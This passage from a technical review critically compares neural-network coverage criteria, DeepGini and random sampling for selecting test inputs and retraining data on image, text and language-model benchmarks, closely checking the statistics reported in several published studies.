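The scores near 0.638 are also suspicious, because they are too similar. NAC(0) and all three settings of both NBC and SNAC scored 0.638 or 0.639 under total ordering. Under the strictest settings of NBC and SNAC, the whole pool covers only two targets, so nearly all images must have tied at zero. Random tie-breaking would have put these scores near 0.5 and made them differ by a few hundredths. The similarity suggests that the program left tied images in a fixed order in which the faults happened to come early. If so, these scores are almost no evidence of how well NBC or SNAC finds faults.

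The same problem may affect surprise coverage. Suppose the images not chosen for coverage were in an order that scores 0.638 by itself. The distance-based version's total of 0.658 would then mean that the 531 images chosen for coverage contained about 15% of the faults, nearly three times as many as a random sample of that size. If the remaining images had been in random order, the same choice would have scored only about 0.55.

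The results for KMNC and NAC(0.75) are more credible. KMNC didn't saturate until it had selected 8,814 images, so ties had little influence. Its score of 0.599 is a modest improvement on a random order. NAC(0.75) scored 0.385 under total ordering, and Weiss and Tonella measured 38.6% in a replication with separately written code and newly trained networks. NAC(0.75) therefore seems to order digit images worse than chance.

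### The larger replication

Weiss and Tonella used four classification tasks, covering digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and film reviews. They trained 100 models for each task, because random differences in training can change how well a selection method works. Each task had an ordinary pool and a shifted pool, which contained the ordinary inputs plus an equal number of corrupted ones. They corrupted images with changes such as noise and blur, and reviews with typing errors and badly chosen synonyms.

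The table shows APFD in percent. The coverage scores are for additional ordering, except for KMNC(2), which uses total ordering. "Shifted" means the pool with corrupted inputs.

| Method | Digits | Digits, shifted | Clothing | Clothing, shifted | Photos | Photos, shifted | Reviews | Reviews, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAC(0.75) | 43.8 | 48.7 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 26.6 | 30.8 |
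| NBC(0) | 56.9 | 53.3 | 42.9 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 50.8 | 60.1 | 54.0 |
| SNAC(0) | 51.6 | 69.5 | 50.4 | 59.5 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| TKNC(1) | 49.8 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 53.7 | 50.1 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| KMNC(2) | 41.0 | 29.8 | 49.5 | 40.1 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 50.1 |
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 72.4 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 68.9 |

Of the 40 coverage scores, 27 are within five points of 50%. DeepGini beats every coverage criterion in every column. NAC is below 50% in all eight pools, so a team using it would probably have done better choosing at random.

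Weiss and Tonella also compared all 39 methods in pairs, correcting for the 741 comparisons. DeepGini's lead over the best neuron coverage methods was large and highly significant. The comparison with random ordering is less formal, because they used the theoretical value of 50% instead of including a random order among the 39 methods.

Surprise coverage did better than most neuron criteria. On the ordinary digits, additional ordering by surprise coverage scored roughly 65%. If the images left over after saturation were in random order, the images that coverage chose must have contained at least 30% of the faults. Coverage chose at most 1,000 images, one per bucket, so they held at least three times as many faults as a random sample of the same size. This is probably the best result for any form of coverage in these experiments, and it fits the theory of partition testing.

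A team with a small budget would gain less from surprise coverage, because almost any image fills a new bucket at first. The early choices are therefore close to a random sample, and rare, surprising images make up a larger share of the later ones. Choosing the most surprising images directly works much better, scoring 92.5% with the distance-based measure and 87.5% with the likelihood-based one. Weiss and Tonella call surprise coverage only mildly inferior to these rankings, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 65%.

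### How a criterion can do worse than chance

A criterion unrelated to errors would score about 50%. NAC scored 26.6% on film reviews, so its ordering is informative, but it tends to put the errors near the end. Reversing an order turns an APFD of x into 1 − x, so labelling the reviews in the reverse of NAC's total ordering would score 73.5%, the same as DeepGini. On the shifted pool, the reversed order would score 69.2%, slightly above DeepGini's 68.9%.

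NAC ranks inputs that strongly activate many neurons highest. These may be inputs with clear, familiar features, which the model usually gets right, while ambiguous inputs may strongly activate fewer neurons. The output layer may add to this effect. LeNet-5 usually has layers of 6, 6, 16, 16, 120, 84 and 10 units. These total 258, the number of neurons Feng and colleagues count, so their count seems to include the ten output neurons. If it does, any image with a top probability above 0.75 has one extra active neuron, which directly raises confident predictions in the total ordering.

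The fixed-budget results from Zhang and colleagues only partly fit this pattern. Selecting tests by neuron coverage found almost no faults for a film review classifier, but for a digit classifier it found more than random selection would have.

KMNC is an even clearer example of how the same property of an input can help one criterion and hurt another. An image that produces many neuron outputs above the training range ranks near the top under SNAC and near the bottom under KMNC. In these tests, such images were more likely to be faults, so SNAC did better than a random order and KMNC did worse. Total ordering scored 70.4% with SNAC and 29.8% with KMNC(2) on the shifted digits, and 59.6% and 40.1% on the shifted clothing images. Each pair of scores adds up to almost exactly 100%.

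If a coverage criterion finds fewer faults than random sampling, a team could in principle reverse it. But the team would need labels to know which direction is right for its own model. A pilot with 50 random inputs and 50 chosen by coverage would rarely be enough to tell, because the difference in FDR would have a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

### Faults found with a fixed budget

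Huang and colleagues made the pools by applying one of seven alterations, such as rotation or blur, to each test image. They then selected 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of each pool and reported the FDR. They used under-trained networks, with accuracies between 79% and 92% on the original images, because well-trained ones make few errors. The coverage criteria were NAC with a threshold of 0.5, KMNC with 1,000 sections and neuron path coverage (NPC).

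The table shows the FDR, in percent, for selections of 5% of the pool. That is 500 images for most datasets and about 1,300 for SVHN, a larger set of photographed house numbers. The last column shows two standard deviations for a random sample of that size, in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | Random | NAC | KMNC | NPC | DeepGini | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
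| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 42.2 | 20.2 | 61.8 | 3.6 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 18.8 | 18.4 | 25.8 | 21.6 | 58.2 | 3.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 35.9 | 31.0 | 57.8 | 4.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 30.5 | 55.0 | 3.8 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 28.8 | 29.1 | 28.8 | 31.0 | 53.2 | 2.4 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 16.0 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 18.9 | 53.0 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 30.9 | 28.4 | 16.4 | 30.6 | 60.2 | 4.0 |
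| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 28.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 26.0 | 50.4 | 3.9 |

Coverage-guided selection beat random sampling in 12 of the 24 comparisons, tied in one and lost in 11. Its average lead was 0.8 percentage points, but that lead disappears if KMNC's result for LeNet-1 on MNIST is excluded. Across all four budgets, it won 41 comparisons, tied three and lost 52. These comparisons aren't independent, because a larger subset usually contains most of a smaller one.

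Nine of the 24 differences between coverage-guided selection and random sampling are larger than two standard deviations, when chance alone would produce about one. Six of the nine favour coverage and three favour random sampling. With 500 labels, KMNC found about 211 faults for LeNet-1 on MNIST, compared with 107 for random sampling. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, KMNC found 82 and random sampling found 155.

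KMNC beat random sampling on three of the four small LeNet networks and tied on the fourth, but on the four deeper networks it lost three times and led once, by 0.2 points. The datasets may explain part of this difference, because MNIST was used only with the small networks and CIFAR-10 only with the deeper ones. Fashion-MNIST and SVHN were used with both. On Fashion-MNIST, KMNC was 4.7 points ahead of random sampling with LeNet-1 and 2.6 points behind with ResNet-20, while on SVHN the two methods were almost equal with either network. The gain on MNIST also agrees with KMNC's score of 0.599 in the DeepGini study. KMNC with many sections may therefore be useful for small digit classifiers, but DeepGini found far more faults in the same pools and ran much faster.

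The surprise methods beat random sampling more often. At the 5% budget, the likelihood-based version beat it in all eight settings, with an average FDR of 40% against 25%, and the distance-based version beat it in five. It isn't clear whether these results support coverage-guided selection. Huang and colleagues describe the methods as choosing inputs unlike the training data, which suggests ranking by surprise, but they also list an upper bound and 1,000 buckets, which only surprise coverage needs.

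*Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* reports exactly the same FDRs for NAC, KMNC, NPC and random selection as the paper on neuron sensitivity selection, and all five of its authors also worked on that paper. The two papers therefore provide only one set of evidence about coverage. Huang and colleagues say their findings agree with earlier work, including the 2022 study that introduced adaptive test selection.

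They also report APFD scores, which can't come from the pools in the FDR table. If 21.3% of a pool's images are faults, the highest possible APFD is about 89%, but they give 99.2% for neuron sensitivity selection with LeNet-1 on MNIST. Rescaling doesn't explain the difference, because the first 20% of images this method chose in the FDR table included 934 correct ones and half of all the faults came later, which limits the rescaled score to 94%. DeepGini's score of 98.23% is almost identical to the 98.22% that Weiss and Tonella found for well-trained networks on ordinary digits, so the APFD scores may come from a pool like that. In that table, coverage beat random selection in only six of 24 comparisons, and NAC lost all eight of its comparisons.

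### A comparison that chose almost everything

*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* compares coverage-guided with random selection on adversarial images. It reports 24 results for each method, from eight pools. NAC had a higher FDR than random selection in 11 of them, and NBC in seven.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The paper divides the number of faults found by the size of the subset or the number of faults in the pool, whichever is smaller. When a random subset contains more inputs than the pool has faults, its expected score is the share of the pool it includes. The networks misclassified between 25% and 42% of the images in each pool, so small random subsets would have scored between 0.25 and 0.42. The reported random scores start at 0.77, which implies that most subsets included more than three-quarters of the pool, and a team that can label that many images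 has little need for a selection method.

One result for random sampling is 1.06, although the maximum possible is 1. The paper's APFD scores are also close to 0.5 for nearly every method, including DeepGini, which scored at least 0.69 in every pool that Weiss and Tonella tested. The comparison therefore can't show whether coverage-guided selection is better or worse than random sampling when the budget is small.

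### Adversarial and corrupted pools

Good models make few errors on standard test sets, so researchers add difficult inputs to produce more faults. These inputs also change what the experiment measures.

In the larger pool that Feng and colleagues used, 80% of the images were adversarial. Nearly all the faults were adversarial images and nearly all the correct inputs were ordinary ones, so the APFD mostly measured whether a method put adversarial images first. DeepGini scored 0.991, while NAC, NBC and SNAC scored between 0.307 and 0.400, which shows that these three criteria tended to place ordinary images ahead of adversarial ones. The scores are very weak evidence of how well a method finds a model's natural errors. A random sample from this pool would also have an FDR of about 80%, so no method could do much better.

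Weiss and Tonella object that adversarial images are unusually easy for DeepGini to find. They add that attacks construct these images using the network's own calculations, so they may not resemble the inputs the model receives in use. When they used corrupted digits instead, DeepGini's score fell to 87.8%. But it scored 98.2% on ordinary digits, so adversarial images can't explain why it beats coverage. Adversarial images mostly make its lead look larger in shifted pools.

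Corrupted inputs in the test pool can make coverage look better at finding faults than it is. A method that could recognise corrupted inputs, but had no other information about errors, would put all the corrupted inputs first, in random order, followed by all the ordinary ones. Its score can be calculated from the accuracies that Weiss and Tonella report.

| Task | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy on corrupted inputs | APFD with corrupted inputs first | SNAC(0) |
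|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99% | 88% | 72% | 69% |
| Clothing | 90% | 54% | 66% | 59% |
| Photographs | 69% | 60% | 53% | 50% |
| Film reviews | 84% | 77% | 54% | 50% |

Recognising corruption would be enough to explain SNAC's best result, the 69% on shifted digits. On the ordinary digits, which were not corrupted, SNAC scored 52%. Recognising corruption is still useful to a team whose pool contains damaged images, for example from a faulty camera, although DeepGini would have found the faults sooner even then.

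The choice of alterations can also put coverage-guided selection at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues measured how often ResNet-20 was wrong on CIFAR-10 images after each kind of alteration. Random samples of blurred images had an FDR of 66%, while those of the other six kinds had FDRs of 15% to 35%. A random sample with equal numbers of each kind would have an FDR of 30%. A method that happened to avoid blurred images would have an FDR of about 24%, close to KMNC's 24.6% for this network.

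KMNC may leave blurred images until late because they add little coverage. In many networks, a neuron that detects nothing outputs exactly 0, and all such outputs fall into the same section, which the first few images already cover. Blurring may remove the edges and textures that would have activated other neurons. Nobody seems to have checked this explanation, but it would be easy to count how many blurred images each method chose. The same count could also be used to tell whether a method that does well has found the model's weaknesses or only the experimenter's most damaging alteration.

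### Settings, repeats and datasets

KMNC also shows how much the settings matter. Weiss and Tonella divided each neuron's range into only two sections to save time, so their poor results for KMNC(2) are not evidence against KMNC(1,000), which uses 1,000 sections. The evidence for KMNC(1,000) comes from far fewer networks: one LeNet-5 in the DeepGini study and eight networks in the study by Huang and colleagues.

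The NAC threshold also differs, at 0.75 in the first two studies and 0.5 in the third. A team has no obvious way to choose the best threshold without labels, so an experimenter who tries several and reports only the best will overstate the results the team can expect.

Only Weiss and Tonella repeated their experiments on many trained models. The learning-based study trained four networks in all, and Huang and colleagues list a single accuracy for each of their eight combinations. The two standard deviations of sampling error in the table above cover variation in which images a method selects, but not variation in training. KMNC might do better or worse than 16.4% if VGG-16 were retrained on CIFAR-10, so a difference too large to be sampling error can still be specific to one trained network.

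The random baseline is more reliable. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the random FDR for LeNet-1 on MNIST is 21.3% at all four budgets, and the other random figures hardly change across budgets. Single random samples would vary more than this, so the figures are probably averages over many samples or the error rate of the whole pool.

Most of the evidence comes from small images in ten classes. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST appear in all the main comparisons, although the detailed DeepGini scores are only for MNIST. The film reviews are the one exception among the studies in the first table, and they produced NAC's worst result, which suggests that conclusions from images may not carry over to other data. Feng and colleagues concluded from their own results that if coverage criteria perform poorly on a dataset as simple as MNIST, engineers should not use them to select tests until someone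 improves them.

Newer ways of using coverage may do better. None of these four studies includes HeatC, which groups similar inputs, or the Markov model method from Shi and colleagues. Both differ enough from neuron counting that NAC's failures are little evidence of how they would perform. Guo and colleagues found that researchers evaluate coverage methods in many different ways, and they call for more standardised benchmarks. A convincing test of a new method would compare it with both random sampling and DeepGini, using ordinary and shifted pools, several small budgets and many trained models.

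## Do the chosen inputs show more kinds of fault and retrain better?

In the experiments that include random sampling, coverage-guided selection has at best a slight advantage in finding more kinds of fault or providing better data for retraining. It could do either without finding more faults overall, so defenders of coverage can argue that counting misclassified inputs is the wrong measure, because a team learns more from ten different errors than from a hundred copies of one.

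### Two ways to count kinds of fault

The simpler way is to count fault types, where each type is a distinct pair of true label and wrong predicted label. This requires no settings, but faults of the same type can have different causes, and a single cause can produce many types. A network that handles blur badly may mistake a blurred 3 for an 8, a blurred 7 for a 1 and a blurred 4 for a 9. These count as three fault types, although adding some blurred images to the training data might fix all three.

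The other way is to cluster misclassified images, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues do to evaluate DeepGD. They reduce the images' VGG-16 features and class labels to fewer dimensions, then run HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. Each of their six combinations of network and dataset had between 85 and 187 clusters, or one for roughly every 8 to 21 misclassified images.

Clustering can split errors of one fault type into separate groups if the images look different, but it misses any cause that VGG-16's features don't capture. HDBSCAN also normally leaves isolated points out of every cluster, so a rare error may not count.

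### Fault types found

Huang and colleagues plotted the share of fault types found as the selection grew from 1% to 20% of the pool. They scored each method by the area under its curve, as a percentage of the area under an ideal curve. A method that finds many types early gets a high score.

| Dataset and network | Random | NAC | KMNC | NPC | DeepGini | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 74.0 | 57.4 | 81.5 | 50.7 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
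| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 65.4 | 55.5 | 55.9 | 61.3 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | 70.0 | 54.1 | 81.6 | 52.8 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 71.6 | 46.7 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 62.3 | 72.1 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 90.0 | 69.8 | 88.4 | 65.6 | 91.5 | 98.2 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 74.6 | 47.2 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 88.5 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 74.2 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 72.7 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 78.5 | 86.1 |

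Random sampling beat coverage in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The two exceptions are KMNC's results on the LeNet-1 networks. KMNC also found more faults than random sampling on those networks, so it may have found more kinds of fault only because it found more faults.

Two other results are harder to reconcile with the defenders' argument, because coverage found more faults than random sampling at every budget but those faults were more alike. For VGG-16 on SVHN, NAC had a fault-type score of 47.2, compared with 74.6 for random sampling. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, KMNC also had a lower fault-type score than random sampling.

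How Huang and colleagues ran the coverage methods may explain part of this. They describe NAC selection as taking the tests with the highest coverage, which is total ordering, but elsewhere in the paper they describe a greedy search that picks tests one at a time. Even a greedy search would make little difference if NAC saturated after a few dozen inputs, as Feng and colleagues found.

*Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* reports that coverage-guided selection mostly stopped finding new fault types once it had found about 80% of them, while the paper's own method found them all. It also concludes that coverage is generally worse than random selection at finding varied faults. The paper shares authors and coverage results with the work of Huang and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

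The defenders' worry about repeated errors applies to DeepGini in two settings, ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. In both, DeepGini found about twice as many faults as random sampling but had a lower fault-type score. Coverage did not solve the problem. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, KMNC scored slightly higher than DeepGini but well below random sampling, so a comparison that left out random sampling would have made coverage look useful.

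ATS, which selects for varied outputs, scored below random sampling in three of the eight settings. Only NSS, the method Huang and colleagues propose, beat random sampling in all eight, though its lead was just half a point for ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST.

### Fault clusters found

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DeepGD with coverage criteria, surprise rankings, uncertainty scores and random selection. The table shows the average number of clusters each method found across the six networks. The figures for NBC and SNAC are also averages over three settings.

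| Method | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.5 | 29.7 | 44.1 |
| NAC(0) | 12.7 | 25.2 | 36.3 |
| NAC(0.75) | 13.2 | 33.0 | 43.8 |
| NBC | 13.6 | 32.3 | 45.7 |
| SNAC | 13.6 | 32.4 | 44.9 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 26.5 | 55.0 | 70.5 |
| Distance-based surprise | 29.3 | 60.7 | 80.8 |
| ATS | 41.6 | 77.5 | 96.1 |
| DeepGini | 41.5 | 77.8 | 98.7 |
| Top probability | 43.3 | 80.7 | 101.5 |
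| DeepGD | 46.3 | 84.7 | 105.0 |

With 100 labels, coverage-guided selection found one or two more clusters than random selection. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the number of faults in a random sample of 100 has a standard deviation of about 3.5 at these error rates, or about 1.4 when averaged over six networks. With 500 labels, the lead had almost disappeared, and NAC(0) was well behind. The comparison leaves out KMNC, which takes much longer to saturate than the criteria in the table.

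Coverage-guided selection also has little room to improve on the variety of faults in a small random sample. Given the networks' accuracies, 100 random inputs would contain about 14 misclassified ones on average, and random selection found 11.5 clusters. Most of the faults in such a sample are therefore already different. A method that found the same number of faults could gain only two or three clusters by avoiding duplicates. Finding more faults helps far more, which is why DeepGini found over three times as many clusters as random selection despite its tendency to pick similar inputs.

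DeepGD did best on average at every budget, and its lead over each uncertainty method was statistically significant across the 18 combinations of network and budget, but it led the top-probability score by only three or four clusters. DeepGD and the clustering both use VGG-16's features, which may favour DeepGD. Its main advantage may be consistency. For LeNet-1 on MNIST with 300 labels, DeepGini found only 60 clusters, compared with 74 for DeepGD and 73 for the top-probability score.

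### Retraining on adversarial images

Feng and colleagues report the strongest retraining result against coverage, using eight combinations of network and dataset. They split each set of adversarial images in half and used each method to rank the images in one half. They then added the first 10% of that ranking to the training data, retrained the network and measured its accuracy on the other half.

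The coverage and surprise coverage methods reached average accuracies of 0.83 to 0.85, and DeepGini reached 0.96. KMNC was too slow to include. The experiment shows that DeepGini chose better training images than coverage did, but without a random baseline it can't show whether coverage helped. The original networks misclassified all of these images, so accuracy started at zero. Retraining on a random 10% would also have raised it well above that, perhaps to about the level that coverage reached.

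*Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks* likewise reports that ATS improved models more than coverage-guided selection did. Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) did include random selection in their comparison in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*. On five image classifiers, with real and adversarial images, selecting inputs by uncertainty scores improved accuracy up to twice as fast as random selection and other methods.

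### Retraining compared with random selection

Weiss and Tonella ran the most careful comparison of coverage-based selection for retraining, using the same tasks and pools as in their fault-detection experiment. They split each pool in two, selected inputs from one part for retraining and measured the retrained model's accuracy on the other.

On the pools with corrupted inputs, retraining on a random selection raised accuracy by 1.84 percentage points for digits, 3.03 for clothing, 0.92 for photographs and 1.17 for film reviews. The table shows how much better or worse the other methods did than random selection, in percentage points.

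| Method | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAC(0.75), additional ordering | +0.03 | +0.33 | +0.12 | −0.64 |
| NBC(0), additional ordering | +0.26 | +0.71 | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| SNAC(0), additional ordering | +0.09 | +0.75 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| TKNC(1), additional ordering | +0.32 | +0.82 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| NAC(0.75), total ordering | −0.86 | −0.62 | −0.03 | −0.78 |
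| NBC(0), total ordering | −1.05 | −0.93 | −0.15 | +0.28 |
| KMNC(2), total ordering | −1.87 | −1.96 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Distance-based surprise | +0.80 | +1.41 | +0.38 | +0.48 |
| DeepGini | +0.89 | +1.30 | +0.57 | +0.37 |

Additional ordering beat random selection in 14 of 16 cases, while total ordering with NAC, NBC or KMNC usually did worse. This is the best evidence that choosing inputs to complement one another helps with retraining. But the average gain from additional ordering was only 0.2 points, compared with 0.8 for DeepGini. Variety may not fully explain the gain, because additional ordering with NBC also placed faults earlier than total ordering did on the digits and clothing.

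Retraining on inputs from the ordinary pools barely improved accuracy. Random selection changed accuracy by between −0.03 and +0.26 points, and the coverage methods did between 0.39 points worse and 0.16 points better than random selection. Weiss and Tonella add that differences between methods were generally small and that chance variation in training strongly influenced the final accuracy.

Their results also show why a random baseline matters. On the clothing pool with corrupted images, retraining with KMNC(2) raised accuracy from 72.17% to 73.24%, but random selection raised it to 75.20%.

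Huang and colleagues also included random selection when they retrained their eight networks. KMNC beat it in all 32 comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.33 percentage points, even for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where KMNC had found far fewer faults. NAC stayed within 0.02 points of random selection, a difference of at most two images in a test set of 10,000. Networks retrained on different data rarely agree so closely, so these figures are hard to interpret unless each is an average over many runs.

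Most of the improvement in this experiment probably came from extra training rather than from the selected inputs. The networks started out under-trained, and Huang and colleagues trained them for another 40 passes over the original training data plus the new images. For LeNet-1 on MNIST, adding a random 5% of the pool raised accuracy by 7.09 points, and adding four times as many images raised it by only 7.26. Retraining a control network without any new images would have shown how much the extra training contributed.

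### How the evaluation data can decide the winner

A retrained model can improve on one kind of input and get worse on another. Suppose model A is 92% accurate on ordinary images and 70% accurate on blurred ones, while model B is 91% and 80% accurate. If 5% of the evaluation images are blurred, A is more accurate overall, at 90.9% against 90.5%. If half are blurred, B is more accurate, at 85.5% against 81%. An experimenter who evaluates on blurred images will therefore favour whichever method selects more of them for retraining, even if users rarely send the model a blurred image.

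Weiss and Tonella's retraining results depend on the evaluation data. DeepGini's advantage over random selection on clothing images was 1.30 points when the pool contained corrupted images and 0.12 points when it didn't. Feng and colleagues used only adversarial images for both retraining and evaluation, so their results don't show how accurate the retrained models were on ordinary inputs.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, found that no existing selection method was best for every mix of data. They proposed a method that accounts for differences between the training data and new data, and report that it improved accuracy by up to 30.09% more than other methods on naturally occurring shifts. They also found that retraining on the selected inputs worked better when the original training data was included.

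Testing a retrained network on the images used to retrain it can inflate its measured accuracy. Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained networks on 300 selected test images and measured accuracy on the whole test set, including those 300. If a method selects 150 misclassified images and the network memorises them, accuracy on a 10,000-image test set rises by 1.5 points even if the network does no better on the other images. DeepGD's lead over the next-best method on these test sets was between 0.01 and 1.32 points.

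They acknowledged the overlap and also tested the networks on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered copies of the test images, where DeepGD again did best. But about 3% of these copies (about 1% for SVHN) were made from images used for retraining. They left coverage and random selection out of the retraining experiment, so it compares DeepGD only with DeepGini, ATS and the top-probability score.

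## Coverage and test selection for large language models

Researchers designed most of the selection methods described so far for models that return a single label. These methods still apply to language models trained as classifiers. Asgari and colleagues tested 17 such models, used to detect duplicated code, security flaws and maintenance problems, and compared 12 ways of choosing inputs with simple random sampling. Uncertainty scores helped find failures early, as they do with images, but the results varied considerably between tasks and models.

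Asgari and colleagues left out models that write code because the usual uncertainty scores describe a single label rather than a sequence of words. Coverage criteria also need adapting, because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its neurons produce new outputs at every token.

### Coverage over a sequence of tokens

A tester has to decide how to combine a neuron's outputs across the tokens of a text. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) averages them over all the tokens. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds the threshold at any generated token or, in a stricter version, at more than r tokens. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses only the last token of the prompt, because the model has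 read the whole prompt by then.

These rules can give different results for the same neuron. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a neuron's outputs at four tokens are 0.1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The average is 0.4, so averaging leaves the neuron uncovered, while the any-token rule covers it. The stricter rule covers it if r is 1 but not if r is 2.

Averaging a neuron's output across tokens can hide a brief activation. A neuron that outputs 0.9 at one token and 0 at the other 99 averages only 0.009. Counting a neuron as covered if it activates at any token has the opposite problem, because a long response gives each neuron more chances to activate. If a neuron has an independent 1% chance of activating at each token, a 10-token response covers it about 10% of the time and a 200-token response about 87% of the time. Ranking prompts by this kind of coverage could therefore do little more than rank them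 by response length.

### Which criteria are practical

Ren and colleagues count the outputs of a model's attention and feed-forward modules as neurons. By that definition, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 2 has about 745,000 neurons, roughly eight times as many as Ma and colleagues counted in ResNet-50. A NAC profile with one true-or-false value per neuron would take 93 kilobytes per prompt, whereas Zhou and colleagues needed about 650 megabytes per prompt for raw activations (5.2 terabytes for 8,000 prompts).

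A harder problem is that several criteria depend on each neuron's range in training, and language models train on so much text that these ranges are hard to measure. Zhou and colleagues rejected KMNC, NBC and SNAC for this reason. They also rejected surprise coverage, which had the best results of any coverage method on image classifiers. Ren and colleagues did use KMNC, NBC and SNAC, apparently with ranges from a much smaller baseline dataset. A neuron's output outside such a range is unusual compared with the baseline, but the neuron may have produced similar outputs many times in training. A set of 5,000 ordinary inputs covered 45% of NBC's targets on Llama 2, whereas 10,000 digit images covered only 8% on LeNet-5.

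Ren and colleagues left out TKNC because of the amount of computation it requires, although Zhou and colleagues used it. They also excluded neuron path coverage, which relies on a technique for classification models, and combination coverage, which requires an exponentially growing amount of computation. The only criteria that both groups considered practical were NAC and NLC.

### Deciding what counts as a fault

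A tester can check a predicted digit against its label, but an open-ended answer has to be judged. Xie and colleagues used one language model to judge whether answers were true and another to detect toxic text. Such judges make mistakes, which affect the fault count. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, and a judge flags 90 of those and 5% of the good ones. It flags 135 answers, a third of them wrongly. A selection method that tends to select good answers the judge wrongly flags would seem to find more faults than it does.

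The same prompt can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, run each input several times and count it as a failure if fewer than half the answers are correct. They also point out that most high-performing language models are closed, so outside testers can only send prompts and read the responses. These testers cannot measure neuron coverage and may not get output probabilities, though the company that built the model can use both.

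### What raises coverage in language models

Ren and colleagues conducted the broadest study of coverage on language models, subtitled *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Transformer-based Language Models*. They selected six models with 12 million to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama. Four of the six tasks were classification, such as sorting news stories by topic, and the other two were translation and summarisation. The coverage criteria were NAC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, two versions of NLC, and a criterion based on causal links between neurons.

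They first tested whether inputs that cause errors raise coverage more than other new inputs do. For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 inputs that the model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had small changes that left the prediction the same, and the other had adversarial changes that made it wrong. They added each set of copies to the originals separately. This is a fairer test than the early experiments on images, which added adversarial inputs without comparing them with other additions of the same size.

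The table shows how much each set raised coverage in the models that, like Llama, generate text from left to right.

| Criterion | Harmless copies added | Error-causing copies added |
|---|---|---|
| NAC(0.75) | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| KMNC(100) | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| NBC | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
| SNAC | 21.8 points | 22.6 points |

Across all 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model type, harmless copies raised coverage by an average of 4.6 points and error-causing copies by 4.8. (Ren and colleagues give the difference as 0.28 points in one place and 0.32 in another, but it is 0.23 when calculated from their table.) Many of the differences were statistically significant, so errors seem to add slightly more coverage. But most of the increase came from adding new text of any kind, so selecting tests for new coverage would favor errors only slightly. NAC(0.75) is a partial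 exception, at least for this type of model.

Coverage was better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two sets of altered copies of a small subset, one of the same size and one larger. They expected the originals to have the highest coverage and the smaller set of copies the lowest, and reported this order in 44 of 56 cases, although their tables list 55. NLC had the expected order in only one of five cases, but it always gave the originals the highest score by a wide margin. It misordered only the two sets of copies, and it isn't obvious that the larger set is more varied.

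Another comparison used 2,500 inputs from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. For example, SNAC on Llama 2 rose from 29% to 33% when the number of inputs doubled, and to 45% when half of them came from a second class.

In the last experiment, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the generation of new test inputs. Random changes to 1,000 starting texts produced 1,589 errors in 10,000 attempts. Keeping altered texts that raised NAC, and altering them again, produced 1,604, a difference that could easily be chance. Using NAC, NBC and SNAC together produced 2,045, or 4.56 percentage points more than random changes, although the paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%. Some of this gain may come from repeated changes rather than coverage, because the guided search could alter the same text several times,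 while the random baseline seems to have altered only the starting texts. In a similar experiment, Xie and colleagues used a better control, which chose at random which altered texts to keep.

None of these experiments selects a fixed number of inputs from a pool and compares the faults found with those in a random sample. Ren and colleagues only suggest that coverage could help a team choose a subset with balanced classes for labelling. Random sampling often balances the classes well enough. For example, a random sample of 200 inputs from a large pool with four equally common classes would contain about 50 from each, with a standard deviation of about 6. Coverage could help more if some classes were rare.

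### Ordinary and hostile prompts

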